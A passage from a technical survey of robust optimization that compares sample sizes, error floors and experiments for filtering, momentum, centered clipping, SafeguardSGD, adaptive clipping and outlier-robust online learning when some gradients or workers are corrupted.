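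Gao and colleagues need far fewer samples and no condition on the individual losses beyond the bound s on the directional noise. Only the average f has to be convex and smooth. Before looking at the data, they lay a fine net of points over the domain, so that every point lies within s√ε/L of the net. Each step of their algorithm then works as follows:

1. Find the net point x′ nearest to x(t).
2. Run a filter on the gradients of all n examples at x′.
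3. Move from x(t) against the resulting estimate, and if the step leaves the domain, return to the nearest point inside it.

By smoothness, the true gradients at x(t) and x′ differ by at most L · s√ε/L = s√ε, so moving to the net adds no more error than corruption already causes. The net is fixed in advance, so if the filter succeeds at all net points at once, it succeeds at whichever ones the iteration visits, and the algorithm can reuse the full data set at every step.

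The algorithm never stores the net, which is enormous. The net can be a regular grid, so the algorithm finds the nearest point by rounding each coordinate. With d = 10,000, s = L = D = 1 and ε = 0.01, it rounds to the nearest multiple of 0.001. The grid has roughly 10^30,000 points, but the error bound depends on this number only through its logarithm, which is about 7d. Estimating a mean in d dimensions already requires a number of samples proportional to d, so covering the whole grid adds only a logarithmic factor.

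A gradient error of β costs at most βD in function value, and T steps of size 1/L leave a further LD²/(2T). With enough steps, the excess loss is of order

Ds√ε + Ds√(d/n)

up to logarithmic factors in the second term, which matches the lower bound. About d/ε samples make the second term as small as the first. In the example the first term is 0.1, and the optimization error falls to that level after only five steps. When the floor is high, the number of steps is a minor concern compared with the number of samples.

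Gao and colleagues also analyze the more obvious algorithm, which estimates the gradient at x(t) itself. It achieves the same rate, but the proof again needs smooth individual losses and bounded gradient errors. These assumptions ensure that a set of examples that works at one point also works nearby. If f has kinks, Gao and colleagues shift the argument of each example's loss by a small random vector, which makes the average loss smooth. The largest slope of f then adds to s in the bound.

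They argue that the sample size in the SEVER paper is too low and should contain a further term of order dρ⁴/s⁴. But that term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the squared gradient errors, ρ². The original proof cites a Chernoff bound, whose multiplicative form also uses the fact that the squared errors have a mean of at most s², and this makes the extra term unnecessary. Even without that term, SEVER's required sample size is much higher, as the table shows for noise of equal strength in every direction, ignoring constants and logarithms.

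| Design | Handling of points that depend on the data | Order of the sample size | For d = 10,000 and ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | New batch at each step | d²/ε per step | 10 billion per step |
| SEVER | One set of clean examples that works everywhere | at least d²/ε | at least 10 billion |
| Gao and colleagues | Guarantee at all points of a fixed net | d/ε | 1 million |

The first figure reflects the available analysis of the recursive estimator. With a filter in its place, a batch of about d/ε would do.

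### Large networks

For a model with d = 1,000,000 parameters and ε = 0.01, d/ε is 100 million examples. With only a million examples, the second term in the bound is Ds, ten times the error due to corruption. Storing 100 million gradients at four bytes per number would also take 400 terabytes of memory. A program could store the examples instead and recompute their gradients, but it would have to recompute them for every pass of the power method, in every round of the filter, at every step of gradient descent.

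A million parameters is also few for a modern network. The GPT-2 model in Nobile and Grohs's clipping experiments has 124 million, so d/ε is 12.4 billion. The theorem does not cover such models, because their losses are not convex. SEVER's guarantee extends to non-convex losses, but it requires even more examples.

These sample sizes are worst cases, and the term Ds√(d/n) applies to clean data as well. Networks often learn from fewer examples than they have parameters, so their gradients must have more structure than the worst case. One possibility is that the noise is concentrated in few directions. At a fixed point, a filter needs about r/ε vectors, where r = σ²/s² is the intrinsic dimension of the noise, or 10,000 vectors for r = 100 and ε = 0.01. The bound of Gao and colleagues does not improve as much, because covering the net still introduces a factor of d. Fresh batches need no net,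 so they may require fewer examples overall when the noise is low-dimensional. A thousand steps with 10,000 gradients each would use 10 million examples, a tenth of the 100 million above.

Small batches are a problem if the noise is spread over all directions. With 1,000 gradients in a million dimensions, the largest sample variance of clean Gaussian noise in any direction is about 1,060s², so a filter cannot use a threshold below that. By the variance inequality from the previous section, a filter with this threshold rules out only shifts of more than about 3.3s, whereas the target for ε = 0.01 is 0.1s. The random error of such a batch is even larger, but it cancels over many steps, while a shift in the same direction in every batch persists.

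Diakonikolas and colleagues also note that real gradients often vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in all others. This is a problem because the guarantee depends on the largest of these variances. They suggest training networks to produce features that are roughly independent, vary little and predict well, though it is not clear how to learn such features from corrupted data.

### Accelerated and Newton methods

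Faster methods reach the error floor sooner but do not lower it. Marchis and Loh (2025) combine Nesterov's momentum with robust gradient estimates, mainly for heavy-tailed data, in *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation*. They conclude that for smooth, strongly convex functions, momentum reduces the number of steps only by a constant factor, because gradient descent also converges geometrically.

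That constant depends on the curvature. For L/μ = 100, accelerated methods need about a tenth as many steps as gradient descent. If every step uses a fresh batch, the batches can then be ten times larger with the same total number of samples, which reduces the sampling error by a factor of about three but leaves the error due to corruption, s√ε, unchanged.

Newton's method also uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, to adjust each step to the curvature in every direction. *Robust empirical risk minimization via Newton's method* (Ioannou, Pydi and Loh, 2023) replaces both the gradient and the Hessian with robust estimates, and chooses the step size by comparing robust estimates of the loss. Close to the minimizer, the method always takes full steps and converges quadratically to a small ball around x\*. Quadratic convergence means the error after each step is proportional to the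 square of the previous error, so a distance of 0.1 might become 0.01 and then 0.0001.

The size of the ball depends on the gradient estimate, because the iteration stops where the estimated gradient is zero. Errors in the Hessian change only the path the iteration takes to get there. With s = μ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the ball has a radius of about 0.1, so the method may reach it before quadratic convergence brings much benefit. The method helps more when the curvature differs greatly between directions and gradient descent is slow from the start.

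Each step is computationally demanding, however. Ioannou and colleagues use the same recursive estimator as Prasad and colleagues, which takes time of order d³ for a vector in d dimensions, or about a trillion operations for d = 10,000. At that dimension, the Hessian has another 100 million entries. For high-dimensional problems, they propose a less demanding way to compute the steps, based on the conjugate gradient method, but they offer only conjectures about its convergence.

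### Streams and limited memory

A filter can process a stream of gradients without storing them all. Under Huber contamination, every new gradient comes from the same distribution as long as x stays fixed, so the algorithm can compute each average and each power-method step from new gradients and discard them immediately. It keeps only a list of rules, each with a center, a direction and a cutoff, and ignores any later gradient that violates one of them.

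A rule takes up about 80 kilobytes in 10,000 dimensions, so ten rules need less than a megabyte. But the algorithm uses many more gradients. With ten rounds of 20 power-method steps and a million gradients per step, it would read 200 million gradients for a single estimate. The memory saving disappears if the adversary forces the filter to run for thousands of rounds.

This scheme is less safe against an adversary that can time its replacements, because the adversary could send harmless vectors while the algorithm looks for suspicious directions and harmful ones while it computes the final average. A filter that stores its vectors avoids this because it tests the same vectors that it averages.

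### Estimates that cannot wait

An iterative method also has to act on each estimate before the next data arrive. *Online Robust Mean Estimation* (Kane, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2023) studies how this constraint affects the error. In its model, n sensors each report a vector in each of T rounds, and a fraction ε of the sensors is corrupt throughout. After every round, the algorithm has to commit to an estimate of that round's mean. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors over all rounds.

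An offline algorithm, which can wait until all the reports are in, could treat each sensor's reports as one long vector. If the variance of these vectors is at most s² in every direction, the algorithm's total error would be of order s√ε. Kane and colleagues give an efficient online algorithm with an error of order s√ε ln T. If the noise has tails like a Gaussian's and the covariance is known, the online error is of order sε√(ln(1/ε)) ln T. Both online errors are only a factor of ln T larger than the corresponding offline errors.

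Running a separate filter in each round is much worse, because an error of s√ε per round adds up to s√(εT). For s = 1, ε = 0.01 and T = 1,000, the total errors are about 3.2 for separate filters, 0.7 for the online algorithm and 0.1 for the offline one, ignoring constants. The online algorithm does better than separate filters because it can use a sensor's earlier reports to judge its later ones, which keeps a corrupt sensor from doing the same damage in every round.

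Kane and colleagues also show that the factor ln T can disappear when the coordinates are independent and at least their fourth moments are bounded. But the algorithm that achieves this is inefficient, and the number of sensors it needs grows exponentially with the total number of coordinates over all rounds.

Kane and colleagues cite distributed training as a motivation, but their theorems do not directly cover gradient descent. The theorems assume that the distribution of all the reports is fixed in advance, whereas in gradient descent each estimate determines where the next gradients are computed. The advantage over separate filters also depends on knowing which sensor sent each report. If gradients are anonymous, a new one cannot be checked against earlier ones from the same sender.

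## Workers with fixed identities: what memory removes and what remains

In distributed training, a central server combines the workers' gradients into each step. The server knows which worker sent each gradient, so if the same workers stay corrupted, it can use past gradients to detect corruption too small to notice in a single round. This memory removes the part of the bias floor that comes from gradient noise, but not the part that comes from differences between the honest workers' data.

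Let b of the n workers be bad, so that ε = b/n, and let σ bound the total noise in one worker's gradient. The results before the discussion of differing data assume that all honest workers draw their examples from the same distribution.

### The cost of ignoring the sender

A method is permutation-invariant if shuffling the senders' names in every round does not change its result. Medians, trimmed means and filters have this property if the server applies them to each round separately. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) proves that every permutation-invariant method can end with an error in function value of order εσ²/μ, however many rounds it runs.

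The proof compares two problems that look the same if you can't tell which worker sent which gradient. Suppose there are 1,000 workers and σ = μ = 1. In the first problem, all workers are honest. Each sends x − 10 with probability 1% and x otherwise, so the average gradient is x − 0.1 and the minimizer is 0.1. In the second problem, the honest workers always send x, so the minimizer is 0, but 60 workers are bad. In every round, about ten of them send x − 10, imitating the rare gradients of the first problem.

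Without worker identities, the server receives the same collection of vectors in both problems. It can tell the problems apart by counting how often each worker sends the rare gradient. Over 1,000 rounds of the first problem, each worker sends it about ten times. In the second, each bad worker sends it about 167 times and the others never do.

If the adversary can choose different bad workers in every round, it can spread the rare gradients evenly over all 1,000 workers, so the tallies match too. The lower bound then applies to every method, with or without memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, so that a bad worker cannot come back under another name.

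The theorem also requires at least 4(1 + ln T) bad workers for T rounds, so that there are enough to imitate the rare gradients in every round. For 10,000 rounds that is 41, so the theorem does not formally cover small clusters.

But small clusters are vulnerable in practice. In 2019, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg published an attack in which the bad workers all shift their gradients the same way, by a fraction of the standard deviation in every coordinate. Each shifted gradient stays within the honest spread, so a rule that uses only one round's gradients cannot single it out. If the shift has length 0.3σ, the shifts in one worker's gradients add up to 0.3σT after T rounds, while the honest noise adds up to about σ√T. The accumulated shift exceeds the accumulated noise after about 11 rounds and is ten times larger after about 1,100.

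### Averaging over time

Karimireddy and colleagues use this difference without trying to identify the bad workers. Each honest worker i sends a running average of its gradients, known as worker momentum:

m(i, t) = w g(i, t) + (1 − w) m(i, t−1)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and the average covers roughly the last 1/w rounds. Practitioners usually report 1 − w as the momentum, so a momentum of 0.99 means w = 0.01. In the long run the noise in m has size σ√(w/(2 − w)), which is 0.07σ for w = 0.01. A constant shift of 0.3σ keeps its full size, so it now lies well outside the spread of the honest vectors. Bad workers can send any vector instead of an average, but to do lasting damage they must keep sending vectors that differ from the honest ones, which are now much closer together.

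The server can then apply a rule that uses only the vectors from the current round, because those vectors already contain the memory. The lower bound no longer applies, because swapping gradients between workers would change their running averages.

Old gradients come from earlier points, so a long average can be out of date. The theorem therefore sets the weight in proportion to the step size, w = 8Lη. If the steps have length η‖m‖, the iterate moves about ‖m‖/(8L) during the 1/w rounds that the average covers. By smoothness, the gradient then changes by at most ‖m‖/8, which is small compared with ‖m‖.

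### Centered clipping

To combine the averages, the server clips each one's deviation from the previous round's result, v, and adds the mean of the clipped deviations to v:

v(new) = v + (1/n) Σ clip(m(i) − v, λ)

This method, called centered clipping, allows a much lower threshold than clipping around zero. Suppose the honest averages scatter by 0.07 around (10, 0) and 5% of the workers are bad. Clipping around zero needs λ of at least 10 to leave the honest vectors intact, and bad workers who send (−10, 0) then move the mean by 1. If v is already near (10, 0), the server can set λ with the earlier formula σ/√ε, using the reduced noise of 0.07 for σ. This gives λ = 0.31, and the bad workers can move the result by only 0.016 per round. Any error from the previous round shrinks by a factor of about 20, because the honest 95% of the workers move v back toward their mean.

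With the threshold set this way, the squared error of the result is of order εwσ². Since w is proportional to η, smaller steps now reduce the adversary's influence, just as they reduce ordinary noise. For non-convex functions, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient over T steps is of order

√((σ²/T)(1/n + ε))

ignoring constants and the dependence on L and the starting point. It goes to zero as T grows. Additional honest workers reduce the first term in the bracket but not the second. With 20 workers and two bad ones, 1/n is 0.05 and ε is 0.1, so the run needs about three times as many steps as it would without bad workers.

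The proven constants are far worse. The guarantee for centered clipping covers ε up to 0.1 and bounds the squared error by 4,000ε times the mean squared distance between two honest vectors, plus a term for a poor starting point. Repeating the clipping reduces that term, but at ε = 0.1 each repetition is guaranteed to cut it by only 3%. With L = σ = 1, a starting value 1 above the minimum and two bad workers out of 20, the full theorem guarantees an average squared gradient of 0.01 only after about 1.2 trillion steps. Without bad workers, it guarantees the same result after about 1.3 million. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimize these constants.

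Convergence is provably faster if each worker corrects its running average for the movement of the iterate. The worker computes the gradient of the same examples at the old and new points and adds the difference to the running average. The average squared gradient then falls as 1/T^(2/3) instead of 1/T^(1/2), but this also requires the gradients of individual examples to change smoothly.

### Tests with 25 workers

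Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They tested five aggregation rules against four attacks, using 25 workers and 32 examples per gradient. Without momentum, every rule, including centered clipping, lost much of its accuracy against the attack that shifts gradients slightly. Momentum of 0.9 or 0.99 generally made training faster and more accurate under all the rules. Centered clipping did best in almost every test, and it nearly matched training without bad workers against the two attacks that build up over time.

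The theory does not cover these tests because the share of bad workers was too high. The main text lists 11 bad workers for one attack and five for the others, while the appendix lists 11 for all of them. The strength given in the appendix for the small-shift attack matches 11 bad workers. Even five out of 25 is twice the share the theorem allows.

Without momentum, clipping thresholds from 0.1 to 1,000 gave similar final accuracy. Ordinary gradients in this kind of training are probably much shorter than 1,000, so at the highest threshold the server did little more than average the gradients it received. These results are therefore stronger evidence about the value of momentum than about the best threshold.

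Another test had no bad workers, but some classes of handwritten digits were much rarer than others. Each worker computed its gradient from a single example. Median-based rules learned only the two most common classes, which made up 75% of the data, because they treated gradients from the rare classes as outliers. Centered clipping learned the rare classes too.

### Excluding workers

A server can also keep the evidence itself and exclude workers whose vectors drift too far from the others'. Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, developed such a method for convex functions. They assume that no honest gradient error is ever longer than ρ. The server keeps two running sums for each worker i:

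- the sum of its gradients g(i, t);
- the sum of the inner products ⟨g(i, t), x(t) − x(0)⟩.

It excludes a worker permanently if either sum is too far from a typical worker's. It also excludes a worker whose gradient in the current round is more than 4ρ from a typical one.

The two sums follow from how a bad gradient does harm. If e(t) is the error in a worker's gradient at step t, its contribution to the final gap in function value is proportional to ⟨e(t), x(t) − x\*⟩. The server doesn't know x\*, but this product equals ⟨e(t), x(t) − x(0)⟩ + ⟨e(t), x(0) − x\*⟩. The sum of inner products tracks the first term. In the second term, x(0) − x\* is constant, so the total harm from that term is small if the errors e(t) add up to a short vector, which the sum of gradients checks. The inner products are needed to detect a worker that pushes one way early on and the other way later, because its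 errors could cancel in the sum of gradients.

For a run of 10,000 steps with ten workers and a 1% failure probability, the threshold for the sum of gradients is about 1,740ρ. A worker that pushes in a constant direction by more than about 0.17ρ per step will cross it by the end. In a run of a million steps, the limit is about 0.02ρ per step. The undetectable push shrinks as the run gets longer, so there is no floor. If the minimizer lies within R of the start, the gap in function value is of order

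LR²/T + ρR/√(nT) + ερR/√T

up to logarithmic factors. Only the last term comes from corruption, and Alistarh and colleagues prove that no method can improve its order. It is smaller than the ordinary noise term as long as ε is below 1/√n, or fewer than ten bad workers out of 100.

Their method does not carry over to neural networks. Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tried it on an image classifier and found a simple attack that made it exclude most honest workers, diverge or reach very poor solutions. They proposed SafeguardSGD, which adds up each worker's gradients over two time windows of different lengths. In each window, it picks a worker whose sum is close to those of more than half of all workers and excludes anyone too far from it. For L = ρ = 1, SafeguardSGD reaches a gradient of length a in about (ε² + 1/n)F/a⁴ steps,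 where F is again the initial gap in function value. With added random noise and d times as many steps, it also avoids saddle points, where the gradient is zero but f still curves downward in some direction.

The corresponding formula for worker momentum contains ε instead of ε². With 1% corruption and a very large number of workers, SafeguardSGD therefore needs about a hundredth as many steps. This advantage comes from assuming that honest errors have a maximum length, which leaves the adversary no rare, extreme gradients to imitate. Gaussian noise violates this assumption, but Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that their results extend to noise whose length has Gaussian-like tails.

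They also tested SafeguardSGD by training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with four bad workers out of ten. Training on the honest gradients alone gave 91.7% accuracy. The table compares SafeguardSGD with the best of four methods that use only the current round.

| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Best method without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Small shift in a constant direction | 91.8% | 33.4% |
| Gradient with reversed sign | 92.1% | 59.7% |
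| Gradient from false labels | 92.4% | 91.7% |
| Gradient from 1,000 steps earlier | 91.4% | 77.3% |
| Reversed gradient, scaled by 0.6 | 89.3% | 74.5% |
| Reversed gradient, scaled by 0.7 | 92.1% | 33.4% |

Allen-Zhu and colleagues designed the two scaled attacks to evade their own method. At a scale of 0.6, SafeguardSGD detected none of the bad workers. The average of all ten gradients still points along the true gradient, at 36% of its length, which may be why accuracy fell by only about two points. At 0.7, the method began to detect some of them. It detected no bad workers in the attacks with false labels or old gradients, but these attacks did little harm.

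Permanent exclusion risks losing an honest worker that fails only temporarily. SafeguardSGD can readmit all workers at regular intervals, and it still performed well against the small-shift attack when it readmitted them every six passes through the data. Choosing its thresholds required a trial run on a worker known to be honest, and such a worker may not be available.

Karimireddy and colleagues found another weakness in SafeguardSGD: it uses a worker's vector before deciding whether to exclude the worker, so every bad worker gets at least one vector through. In their tests, when bad workers sent vectors with a standard deviation of 100 million, a single round destroyed the model, while centered clipping was unaffected. A check on the current round, like the one in the 2018 method, would prevent this.

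### When honest workers have different data

In federated learning, workers such as phones or hospitals train a shared model on their own data, which differ from worker to worker. An honest worker with unusual data deviates from the others in the same direction every round, as a bad worker would. Averaging over time makes this deviation easier to see but does not show whether the worker is honest.

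Let f now be the average loss of the honest workers. At any point x, the mean squared distance between the honest workers' exact gradients and ∇f(x) is at most G² + B²‖∇f(x)‖², where G and B are constants.

A small example shows why G alone causes a floor. Suppose 17 workers have quadratic losses with curvature 1. Four have their minimum at 13, nine at 0 and four at −13. All of them send exact gradients of these losses, but either the first four or the last four are bad and have invented theirs. If the last four are bad, the honest minimizer is 4 × 13/13 = 4. If the first four are bad, it is −4. The server receives the same vectors from the same workers either way, so any answer is at least 4 from the correct minimizer in one of the cases. Its loss there is at least 8 above the minimum. In this example G = 6 and B = 0, and the general form of the unavoidable loss is

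(b/(n − 2b)) · G²/(2μ)

There is no noise in the example and every worker behaves consistently, so neither more rounds nor better records would help.

### A lower breakdown point

The assumption B = 0 is often unrealistic. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from least-squares regression in which one worker has gradient x and another has gradient 0. Each differs from the average by x/2, which grows without limit as x grows, so no finite G is enough when B = 0. With G = 0 and B = 1, the condition holds exactly.

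They prove that when B is positive, the breakdown point is below one half. No method can guarantee any error bound unless

b/n < 1/(2 + B²)

With four bad workers out of 17, B² must be below 2.25. A variation of the example above gives the same limit. The nine workers in the middle now have constant losses, with gradient 0 everywhere, and the other two groups have their minima at z and −z. The honest minimizer is then z or −z, depending on which group is bad. The honest gradients satisfy the condition with G = 0 and B² = 9/4 for any z, so the adversary can make the error as large as it likes by increasing z. This happens even though the honest minimizer minimizes every honest worker's loss, since the constant losses are the same everywhere.

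Below the breakdown point, Allouah and colleagues prove that the error in function value is at least

(1/(8μ)) · bG²/(n − (2 + B²)b)

For convex losses, they also show that the condition holds with B² = 2L/μ − 1, where L is now the largest curvature of any honest worker's loss. If L/μ = 100, then B² = 199, and the guarantee requires fewer than one bad worker in 201. The true B can be much smaller, so the method may tolerate a larger fraction of bad workers than this general formula guarantees.

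### The floor for a given aggregation rule

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, work out how the floor depends on the aggregation rule. They measure a rule's accuracy by a constant κ, with smaller values meaning a more accurate rule. For any n vectors and any choice of n − b honest ones, the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average must be at most κ times the mean squared distance of the honest vectors from their average. No rule can have κ below b/(n − 2b), which is 4/9 when b = 4 of n = 17 workers are bad.

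A robust rule can return the wrong average even when every worker is honest. If 13 of the 17 workers send 0 and four send z, the rule has to return 0, because those 13 could be the only honest workers, and they agree exactly. If all 17 are honest, the correct average is 4z/17, not 0.

Ruan and colleagues prove that without momentum, the average squared gradient falls to a floor of order

κ(G² + σ²)/(1 − κB²)

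With worker momentum, the floor is of order

κG²/(1 − κB²)

One displayed formula in the preprint swaps G and B, but the theorems place them as they are here. For functions that satisfy a condition weaker than strong convexity, the same expressions divided by μ give the floor in function value. Momentum does not improve the convergence rate, which is 1/√T in general and 1/T under that condition.

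The floor with momentum follows from Ajalloeian and Stich's theorem on biased gradients. Once momentum has averaged out the noise, the rule's squared error is at most κG² + κB²‖∇f(x)‖². Their theorem applies with β² = κG² and m = κB², and its last term, β²/(1 − m), is the floor. If κB² reaches 1, the error can be as large as the gradient and cancel it. For κ = 4/9, this happens at B² = 2.25, the same limit as before. The table gives the floor for this κ, which is the best possible.

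| B² | Floor of the squared gradient |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44G² |
| 1 | 0.8G² |
| 2 | 4G² |
| 2.2 | 20G² |

Ruan and colleagues also give a matching lower bound, using an aggregation rule that errs in the worst way κ permits. Their proof is incomplete near the breakdown point, because its bound never exceeds about 7κG², while the upper bound grows without limit. An example with four honest workers fills the gap. In one dimension, their gradients differ from ∇f by √2·G, −√2·G, √2·B∇f and −√2·B∇f, so the mean squared difference is G² + B²‖∇f‖². If the rule always errs by the full permitted amount in the harmful direction, the iteration stops where ‖∇f‖² = κ(G² + B²‖∇f‖²), and solving for ‖∇f‖² gives the upper bound. For noise without momentum, their proof establishes a floor of order κσ² but doesn't show that it grows near the breakdown point.

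A lower bound of this kind applies to analyses that use only κ, so a particular rule may do better. But the κ proven for common rules is much larger than the best possible value. One of the stronger guarantees is for nearest-neighbor mixing, in which the server replaces each vector with the average of the n − b vectors closest to it and then applies a standard rule such as the trimmed mean. With four bad workers out of 17, its proven κ is about 7.6, compared with a best possible value of 0.44, and the guarantee requires B² to be below 0.13.

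The time needed to reach the floor also depends on κ. In *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) separate the error into a part that stays and a part that shrinks with more gradients, and prove lower bounds on both for B = 0. For non-convex functions, once noise dominates, the number of rounds is proportional to κσ² + σ²/(n − b). With κ = 4/9 and 13 honest workers, this is about seven times as many rounds as the honest workers would need alone. Shi and colleagues also construct methods that match the non-convex bounds up to logarithmic factors, but in the strongly convex case a gap remains that depends on L/μ. For L/μ = 100, their method's guaranteed floor, measured as the length of the gradient, is ten times the lower bound.

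### Separating noise from differing data

Ruan and colleagues tested the two parts of the floor separately by training a small network on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits. They divided the data among 17 workers and compared four robust aggregation rules with ordinary averaging over the honest workers. The first two tests had no bad workers.

When the workers had very different data but low noise (64 examples per gradient), momentum made almost no difference, and all the robust rules did noticeably worse than averaging. With similar data but high noise (one example per gradient), momentum improved the robust rules from much worse than averaging to about as good. Both results agree with the theory, in which momentum removes σ from the floor but leaves G.

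They then combined very different data with high noise and made four of the 17 workers bad. Momentum reduced the error under all three attacks, but a gap to honest averaging remained. They found the same pattern with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, using four examples per gradient and dividing the data less unevenly. They tuned the step size for every configuration and reported the best final result, so a user who cannot tune under attack may see a larger gap.

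### Adaptive clipping in federated learning

Many implementations clip the workers' gradients before applying a robust rule. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) proves that this combination has no finite κ when the clipping threshold is fixed. If all honest workers send the same vector, their spread is zero, so a rule with any finite κ has to return that vector. But if the vector is longer than the threshold, clipping shortens it, and the combination returns the shortened vector instead.

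Adaptive robust clipping (ARC) instead sets the threshold from the current gradients. The server sorts the gradients by length and clips the k longest to the length of the next one, where k is 2b(n − b)/n rounded down. With four bad workers out of 17, it clips the six longest gradients to the length of the seventh. Since k is at least b, the k + 1 longest gradients include at least one from an honest worker, so after clipping no gradient is longer than the longest honest one.

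Clipping weakens the worst-case guarantee because it can increase κ by as much as 2b/(n − 2b). For four bad workers out of 17, the best possible κ rises from 4/9 to 4/3, which lowers the limit on B² from 2.25 to 0.75. In experiments, however, ARC helped considerably when the workers' data differed a lot. The 2025 paper by Allouah and colleagues reports the highest accuracy reached during training under the most damaging of five attacks. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 with one bad worker out of 17. All the robust methods used nearest-neighbor mixing.

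| Method | Uneven data | Very uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 51.6% | 40.7% |
| Trimmed mean with ARC | 67.8% | 60.5% |
| Geometric median | 41.2% | 16.0% |
| Geometric median with ARC | 67.0% | 60.0% |
| Averaging, no bad workers | 76.5% | 70% |

On MNIST with ten honest workers and one bad one, ARC raised accuracy from about 15% to over 85% when the data were divided most unevenly. ARC made little difference when the data were moderately uneven, unless many workers were bad.

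Fixed clipping thresholds were unreliable. With 15 workers and very uneven data, a threshold of 2 was the best of the four tested when three workers were bad, but accuracy fell below 50% with a fourth bad worker. When the data were divided most unevenly, a threshold of 20 worked much better than 2. A threshold of 2 protected against reversed gradients but failed completely against false labels. ARC matched or outperformed the best fixed threshold in every setting.

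The paper's explanation is that training usually starts where the honest gradients are fairly short. The lower bounds for differing data allow the honest minimizers to be very far from the start, like z and −z in the example above, which makes the honest gradients there very long. If the honest gradients at the start have a known maximum length, this construction is impossible, and ARC keeps the adversary's vectors within the range of the honest ones. The paper proves that ARC can achieve an error below the general lower bound under this condition. But the theorem applies only when b/n is within a fraction of about 1/640 or less of the breakdown point, so for a few dozen workers it covers at most one value of b.

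A further experiment supports the explanation. The researchers made the starting point progressively worse by multiplying the initial parameters by factors of up to five. ARC kept most of its advantage at moderate factors but lost it at a factor of five, where ordinary training without bad workers also failed.

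## Conditions under which the error vanishes

The lower bounds rest on four assumptions: the corruption fraction does not depend on the length of the run, the adversary can aim its corrupt gradients, the honest gradients are noisy, and the algorithm can't be certain that any particular gradient is clean. If one of these assumptions fails, the error can go to zero, even when the algorithm has no worker identities to exploit.

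### Corruption that becomes rarer

If q, the number of corrupt gradients, grows more slowly than the number of steps T, the corruption fraction falls over a run and Jiang and colleagues' error bound for clipped SGD goes to zero. Whether the corruption also slows convergence depends on how fast q grows and on the noise.

Much of the work on this question comes from online convex optimization, where the loss may change at every step. At each step, the algorithm picks a point, incurs the current loss there, and receives a gradient of that loss at the point. Its regret after T steps is its total loss minus the total loss of a fixed point z. If the losses are random draws with average f, the expected regret divided by T bounds the expected gap between f at the average iterate and f(z).

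Suppose that no clean gradient is longer than ℓ and that the domain has diameter D. Clipping at λ = ℓ leaves the clean gradients unchanged. Each replacement then changes a gradient by at most 2ℓ and adds at most 2ℓD to the regret. Ordinary gradient descent has a regret of order ℓD√T, so the total is of order

ℓD(√T + q)

With ℓ = D = 1 and T = 10,000, the average regret per step is about 0.01 without corruption and 0.02 with 100 corrupt gradients, ignoring constants. With T = 1,000,000, it is about 0.001 without corruption and 0.002 with 1,000 corrupt gradients. About √T corrupt gradients therefore leave the order of the error unchanged, but they make up 1% of the gradients in the shorter run and 0.1% in the longer one. If the share stays at 1% as T grows, the average regret levels off near 0.01.

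*Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers* (van Erven, Sachs and colleagues, 2021) proves that no algorithm can improve the dependence on q. It also finds that neither strong convexity nor independent draws from one distribution is enough to make a constant share of outliers harmless. Independent draws are enough if the outliers are the observations in an extreme quantile of that distribution. *LEARN* (2024) achieves a linear dependence on the number of outliers without knowing that number, even when the comparison point moves.

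*Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization* (Zhang and Cutkosky, 2025) removes the bound on the domain. The algorithm's regret relative to any point z is of order ‖z‖ℓ(√T + q), up to logarithmic factors. The paper proves a matching lower bound using an adversary who replaces q gradients, all pointing the same way, with zeros. The algorithm can't react to these gradients, but a well-chosen z reduces the loss on every one of them.

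Unbounded domains are harder because algorithms designed for them let their iterates grow exponentially to reach distant minimizers quickly. In a simulation with the loss |x − 1|, Zhang and Cutkosky reversed 20 of 400 gradients, and a standard algorithm of this type moved far from 1. Their method clips gradients at ℓ and adds a penalty on distance from the origin. The penalty on the iterates offsets the harm from corruption, and the penalty at a comparison point z is only about qℓ‖z‖. The regret relative to the origin stays constant however many gradients are corrupt.

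The corollary for stochastic optimization assumes a bound only on the expected length of a clean gradient, but the theorem it relies on requires a bound on the length of every clean gradient. Without that bound, clipping at ℓ can itself introduce bias.

If the user doesn't know ℓ, the algorithm has to find a threshold from corrupt data. It can't use the longest gradient so far, because the adversary may have sent it. Zhang and Cutkosky start with a low threshold and double it only after q + 1 gradients have exceeded it. At least one of these must be clean, so the threshold really was too low. In the meantime the method clips some clean gradients, and their bound grows by a term of order

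(q + 1)(‖z‖² + ℓ²)

For fixed ‖z‖ and ℓ, √T corruptions do not change the bound's order in T, but the extra term can be large. With T = 10,000, q = 100 and ‖z‖ = ℓ = 10, it roughly doubles the bound. With ‖z‖ = 1 and ℓ = 100, it makes the bound about 50 times larger. Zhang and Cutkosky do not know whether the factor q in this term is necessary. The user also still has to know q.

Their results also cover small errors in many gradients, where q is the sum of the errors' lengths divided by ℓ. This explains why the bound of Gösgens and Van Parys, whose adversary has a limit on the sum of squared errors, falls more slowly. Under such a limit, the adversary does more damage by making small errors in many gradients. For example, a limit that allows 100 errors of length ℓ also allows 10,000 errors of length 0.1ℓ, and these add up to 1,000ℓ instead of 100ℓ.

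The tolerance for √T corruptions depends on the limit ℓ. If the user knows only that the variance is finite, the upper and lower bounds of Jiang and colleagues show that √T corruptions raise the error from order σR/√T to order σR/T^(1/4). For T = 10,000, the error goes from 0.01σR to 0.1σR. Without the limit, rare gradients can be much longer than the rest, and the adversary does more damage with each replacement by hiding them.

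### Label errors that ignore the data

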